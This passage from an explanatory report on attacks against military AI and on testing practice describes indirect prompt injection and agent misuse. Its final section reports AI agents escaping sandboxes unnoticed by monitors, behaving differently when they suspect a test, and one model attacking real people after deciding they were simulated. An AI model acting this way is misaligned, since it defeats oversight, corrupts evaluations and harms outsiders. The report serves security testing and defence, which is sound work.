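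Smith and Ingram compare these blurred faces with the results of a 2020 attack, which they describe as significant progress. They also cover membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. An opponent that used this on a military system might learn which of its own vehicles the other side has photographed. In model extraction, the attacker builds a copy of the model from its answers to many questions, and can then practice evasion attacks on the copy in private.

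Rounding or withholding the confidence scores makes several of these attacks harder. This conflicts with the advice on calibration, because Heim's rule for when the robot should take a second look at a truck depends on the score. An agency can sometimes show scores to its own operators and hide them from everyone else. Developers can also use differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model, but this usually lowers accuracy.

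Smith and Ingram describe a more recent vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant built on a language model, that could have let an attacker extract data through the documents the assistant consults. The vulnerability did not involve training data. Language models increasingly work with private files they were never trained on, and protecting the training data does not protect those files.

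### The NIST taxonomy and prompt injection

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance for the US government, has a more detailed scheme. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main goals are to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong results (a violation of integrity) and extract private information. For generative AI, which produces text or images, the scheme adds misuse, in which someone gets around a model's safeguards.

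| Attack | Gaston's scheme | Stage in NIST's scheme | Goal in NIST's scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor in an image classifier | Learn, then do | Training and use | Integrity |
| Evasion | Do | Use | Integrity |
| Recovery of training data | Reveal | Use | Privacy |
| Inputs that slow the system down | No clear place | Use | Availability |
| Prompt injection | Do or reveal | Use | Any of the four |

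Gaston's scheme sorts attacks inconsistently. "Learn" describes when an attack happens, while "do" and "reveal" describe its result, so a backdoor fits two categories. An attack that makes a drone's detector too slow to be useful doesn't clearly fit any of them. The scheme is short, easy to remember and good enough for a first conversation with a buyer. NIST's version is better for a test plan because it requires the tester to state what the attacker can access and what they know.

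In prompt injection, which was not on Gaston's slide, an attacker writes instructions that a language model follows against its operator's wishes. In the indirect form, the instructions sit in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. A summary of a supplier's report might then include a false statement that the supplier planted (do), or an assistant might send a confidential file to a stranger (reveal). The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or have to calculate tiny changes to an input. Ordinary sentences can be enough, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text.

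The damage can be greater when the model is an agent, meaning that it can take actions such as running programs or sending messages. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting language models to other software, that let attackers run their own code. They advise limiting all automation in such systems. For example, an agent that cannot send email cannot be tricked by a hidden instruction into emailing a file to an attacker, but such limits also make the agent less useful.

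### Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

An agency with a limited budget might reasonably ask whether an enemy would use these attacks. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, write that academic attacks are often far removed from real operations and may fail in them. An attack that depends on exact pixel values may not survive a change of angle, dust on the lens or image compression. They add that ordinary intrusion is often more practical if the attacker can get into the network. For example, an attacker who can replace the detector's file doesn't need to design a patch to fool it.

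Their examples support this. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These models could run hidden code on the computer of anyone who loaded them, and more turned up in early 2025. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a harmful package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The package collected usernames and files from the computers that installed it. Neither attack exploited anything a model had learned, and established security practices, such as checking where software comes from, apply to both.

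The replies to this vary in strength. Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks on machine learning "have been demonstrated under real-world conditions", and mention cars that swerved into oncoming lanes and people misidentified because of their glasses. But the well-known cases of this kind come from researchers, so they show that such attacks are possible but not that enemies use them. In The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, a former CIA official describes adversarial AI operations as already "reshaping the threat landscape". Classified cases may well exist, but the claim is weak evidence because the public cannot check them.

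A better reply is that attacks on models can require less access. An intruder has to get into a network that the military defends, while a poisoner may only have to publish documents on the open web, and someone using prompt injection may only have to send an email. The two kinds of attack can also be combined, since an intruder who reaches the training data may prefer to plant a hidden backdoor rather than shut the system down and be discovered.

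The objection is strongest against faint changes to pixels, because an enemy can seldom alter images inside someone else's camera. It is weak against prompt injection, which needs little skill and exploits the way people already use language models. Camouflage patches fall in between, because the enemy can put whatever it likes on the wings of its own aircraft but may not know which detector it has to fool, and would struggle to tell whether the patch had worked.

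## Testing and security practices for deployed AI

On his slides, Gaston repeatedly asked where TEVV was in the machine learning pipeline but gave no answer. The failures and attacks described so far suggest what evidence each stage should produce.

### Evidence at each stage of the pipeline

The truck detector's team should start with the data and be able to show where each picture came from, who labeled it, and how many pictures there are for each season, terrain and camera. A count would reveal that the training range never had snow, and a record of sources would help trace poisoned examples. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring, two officials of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), want developers to list models and their data in a software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components.

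Developers should record the code, the settings, the version of the data, and any downloaded model they started from, so that another team can repeat the training run. If the detector later starts missing trucks, engineers can use the record to check whether new data or an altered file caused the problem.

Evaluation should measure error rates in each condition the unit expects to meet, and performance under attack. Siva Kumar and Anderson, in *The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe an experimental US Air Force system for detecting surface-to-surface missiles. Its accuracy was 90 percent at first but about 25 percent in field tests. The developers had trained it on missiles at an oblique angle, and it failed on vertical ones. The field tests exposed the failure in time, and the Air Force never deployed the system.

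At deployment, the evidence has to cover the whole system. The unit needs to know that the file on the drone is the one the testers approved, that it works with the camera and the radio link, and that the operator has a backup if it fails.

Monitoring should show whether conditions in the field still resemble those in the tests. This is hard because pictures from the field don't come labeled with the correct answers. If a truck detector's alarms fall by half, the detector may be failing or there may be fewer trucks. To find out, analysts would have to check a sample of pictures, including some in which the detector found nothing.

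Even all of this would leave gaps. In slides on the Defense Department's 2025 guidebook for testing AI-enabled systems, CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, wrote that "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components". It wasn't feasible for ordinary programs either, since nobody could try every input, but engineers could fill the gaps by reading the code. CSIAC expects evaluators to describe a system's capabilities, limitations and risks beyond the conditions they tested, which will change the cost and schedule of testing.

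### Justified confidence

Gaston's slides cite justified confidence as the goal of all this evidence. They list the headings of "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems", a chapter in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. The headings are TEVV, robust and reliable AI, human-AI teaming, leadership, and accountability and governance, so much of the chapter concerns people and institutions.

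Justified confidence means being as sure of a system as the evidence warrants. Siva Kumar and Anderson report that Jane Pinelis, the Pentagon's chief of AI assurance, preferred the term to "trustworthiness" because trust is difficult to measure, while confidence can be expressed as a number.

Suppose the truck detector flies *n* test missions without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* for which that chance is below 5 percent:

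(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 missions without a failure, the unit can be 95 percent confident that the detector fails on fewer than about 1 percent of missions. It would need about 30,000 such missions to be equally confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the test missions are a fair sample of the real ones. That assumption fails when it snows or when an enemy looks for the missions on which the detector does worst.

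Siva Kumar and Anderson give figures for how far AI security was from this standard in 2023. The computer scientist David Evans told them that an attack on an operating system's protections should have less than a 1 in 400 million chance of success. Attacks on machine learning models hardened with the best methods of the day succeeded about half the time. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a design target and the second comes from determined attackers, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

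### Testing by attack

In 2019, Gaston told the AFCEA conference that adversarial machine learning, which uses attackers' methods, "is a great way to get at testing of machine learning systems." He called for a discipline for doing this.

Testers use ordinary tests to estimate a model's average performance and attacks to search for its worst case. Suppose a detector finds 98 of 100 aircraft in unaltered pictures but only 60 after testers add the best camouflage patch they can design. An enemy free to use any patch of that size can then hold the detector to 60 or fewer, perhaps almost none, because a better patch may exist. An attack can therefore disprove a claim of robustness but cannot prove one. Testers can still use attacks to compare two detectors or to find the smallest patch that defeats each.

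Software engineers have long done something similar with fuzz testing, in which testers feed a program random inputs to see what breaks. Barton Miller, who spoke at the National Academies workshop in April 2026, founded the practice in 1988. A crash is easy to notice, but a detector's wrong answer looks just like a right one, so somebody has to know what is really in each picture to catch the error.

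Red-teaming, in which a team acts as the system's attacker, goes further because the team may attack anything, including the people and the ordinary software around the model. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), most of them from the SEI or elsewhere at Carnegie Mellon, argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cyber red-teaming. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers mentioned a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the system, breaking in through ordinary software, or agreeing on terms with the system's owner beforehand.

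A cyber red team usually begins with a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, resources and habits. The team needs different tests for an opponent who can repaint its trucks but cannot reach the network than for an insider who can replace the detector's file. Sinha and colleagues criticize AI red teams for often skipping this step. Some researchers, for example, work hard to extract forbidden information from a chatbot without asking whether a web search would find it. The red team and the system's owner also agree on rules of engagement, which limit the test, protect the testers legally and specify who will learn the results.

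The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Teams may leave routine steps out of their published papers, and Sinha and colleagues report no trial in which a combined team found more flaws than separate ones. Outside the SEI, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a similar diagnosis in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, arguing that red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in single models and overlooks how models, users and surroundings interact.

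Threat modeling also works less well for AI than for networks, because it relies on knowing what real attackers do. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop of security, AI and legal experts, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) found that attacks on AI had mostly taken place in research settings. A team modeling an enemy's camouflage patches therefore has few real cases to draw on.

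### Reporting flaws that have no patch

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the vendor privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish. The SEI's CERT Coordination Center has long organized this process, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Sinha and colleagues describe a case without such coordination, in which researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

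In 2023, the SEI set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), which Carnegie Mellon University said would analyze and respond to threats and incidents involving AI. It became fully operational that October and serves mainly defense and national security organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. After about six months, its leaders said they had learned that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" and that the tools for finding them "aren't there yet". Lauren McIlvenny, one of the leaders, expected at least 20 percent of the team's structure to change.

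Anyone can now report an AI flaw through FLARE-AI, an open-source platform that SEI staff helped develop. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that a report can go to the SEI, where CERT and AISIRT experts review it and, if necessary, alert every affected vendor.

Fixing reported flaws is the weak point in securing deployed AI. If a researcher reports a pattern that hides trucks from a detector, retraining the detector on pictures with the pattern costs money and has the usual drawbacks of adversarial training. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining may not be feasible, and that developers may then leave systems with known flaws in service. If several units have each tuned their own copy of the detector, the pattern may fool some copies and not others. It can also be hard to say what counts as a flaw, since people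 who wear sunglasses may defeat facial recognition without trying to.

Publishing an unpatchable flaw on the usual schedule could help attackers more than defenders. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer disclosure timelines. They also suggest treating "patterns that hide trucks" as a lasting class of weakness, with each new pattern as a separate case. Meanwhile, the owner should design the rest of the system assuming that the detector can be fooled. The researchers note that conventional security also has unpatchable flaws, such as the Spectre family of processor weaknesses, and handles them in much the same way.

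Incident response is also difficult because incidents are hard to recognize. If the detector misses a convoy, the cause could be a hidden backdoor, a camouflage patch, snow, or ordinary error. AISIRT's leaders said that the complexity of AI systems makes diagnosis harder, and a team that treated every miss as an attack would soon have too few investigators.

### Trust between operators and machines

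Even a well-built detector can do harm if its operators rely on it too much or too little. The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to address this problem, and works on the center with the SEI. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* described it as a pilot to help the armed forces evaluate AI-powered systems. Calibrated trust resembles the calibration of a model's confidence scores, except that it concerns the operator's confidence in the system. If the detector's alarms are right 90 percent of the time on the range but 60 percent in snow, an operator with calibrated trust checks more of them in snow.

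This requires measuring people as well as machines. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, reports that an Army laboratory that studies behavior was assigned to develop standards for measuring such trust in AI-enabled weapons. In April 2025, Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues published a guidebook with recommendations for developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that contain machine learning models. It covers both the trustworthiness of the system and the trust of the operator. The distinction matters because training can raise an operator's trust without making the weapon any better.

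Gaston's most recent public statement on these subjects is a September 2025 Software Engineering Institute (SEI) podcast with Matt Butkovic, who directs work on cyber risk there. The institute's published description lists test and evaluation, the importance of hands-on experience with AI systems, and the government's need to keep working with industry. It gives only topics, not conclusions, so it shows that Gaston was still discussing testing but not whether his view of it had changed.

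### Is AI just another kind of software?

Lai and Spring argue that because "AI is a type of software system", it must be secure by design, meaning that its makers treat customers' security as a core requirement from the start. But Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Gaston quotes on his slides, warn against relying exclusively on earlier engineering practices.

These positions are closer than they sound. Lai and Spring accept that some of the old practices will need additions and that AI-specific problems will remain after developers adopt them all. They describe inputs that force a wrong classification as similar in concept to familiar security flaws but different in practice. The disagreement is also not between CISA and the SEI. Spring worked at the SEI before he moved to CISA. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming belongs within cybersecurity, yet they cite the same paper by Hendrycks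 when they say that many well-known AI flaws have no known fix.

A difference over priorities remains. Lai and Spring hold that AI-specific problems are "primarily important if the AI-enabled software system is otherwise secure", because an attacker can use an easier way into a system that isn't. That is good advice against intruders, but securing a network doesn't stop an opponent from repainting its trucks to fool the AI.

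NIST's recent work gives a rough idea of how much existing security practice applies to AI. The agency keeps a catalog of security controls for government computer systems and is writing overlays, which adapt the catalog to AI. For a draft outline on predictive AI, NIST (2026) matched known attacks on models to controls in the catalog, such as least privilege, which means giving each user, service and model only the access it needs. In the outline's eleven sample controls, NIST marks no changes to the requirements themselves. It proposes only new explanations and, for vulnerability scanning, values for settings that each organization normally chooses.

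This favors Lai and Spring, though the list is incomplete and NIST asked reviewers whether it should add controls that the catalog lacks. The two use cases are predicting when equipment needs maintenance and screening job applicants. The outline assumes that a security failure would have a moderate impact, so a weapon would need stricter protection. NIST acknowledges on its *AI Research* page, updated in August 2026, that existing frameworks cannot fully address evasion, model extraction and other attacks on machine learning.

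The overlays also seem to be late. NIST had planned to publish the first two volumes for comment by the end of June 2026. In October it renamed the project because an executive order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". At that point, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the January outline as the latest text.

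The agenda for the National Academies' workshop suggests that more basic questions are also unsettled. One session was to define what AI security covers and how it differs from cybersecurity and AI safety, and another was to cover how to measure it. The agenda contains no findings, but an established field would probably not need a session to define its scope.

### Models that recognize a test

Hendrycks and colleagues named monitoring as one of four problem areas in 2021, and monitoring agents built on language models has since become harder. Developers often monitor one model with another that reads its actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*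 (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Their study is the basis for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026.

AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, under a monitor with access to their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped the weakest sandbox without an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64 percent of all runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in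 about 16 percent of all runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

In 96 percent of runs in another test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Such awareness matters only if it changes the model's behavior. The test itself then creates a distribution shift, and its result can be badly wrong. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 1 percent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, the testers will measure a rate of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.36 percent. If it suspects one in only 5 percent of real tasks, the rate in use is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.55 percent, about seven times as high.

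The size of the effect in real models is less clear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's own audit, which used tools that examine a model's internal workings. In 43 percent of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the behavior better or worse, or by how much. The problem also doesn't extend to every military system. The truck detector, for example, only labels pictures and doesn't track whether it is on a test range or at war.

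Evaluators can therefore conclude less from an agent's good behavior in a test than from a detector's, but bad behavior is still evidence of a fault. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Because of the incident, a 2025 statement by Sinha and colleagues that misaligned systems "currently appear to pose very little risk" is also out of date.

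AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and before resuming most of its testing it tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Human red teams can promise to leave outsiders alone, but when the attacker is an AI agent, the tester has to enforce the rules of engagement through technical limits because the agent may decide that the outsiders aren't real.
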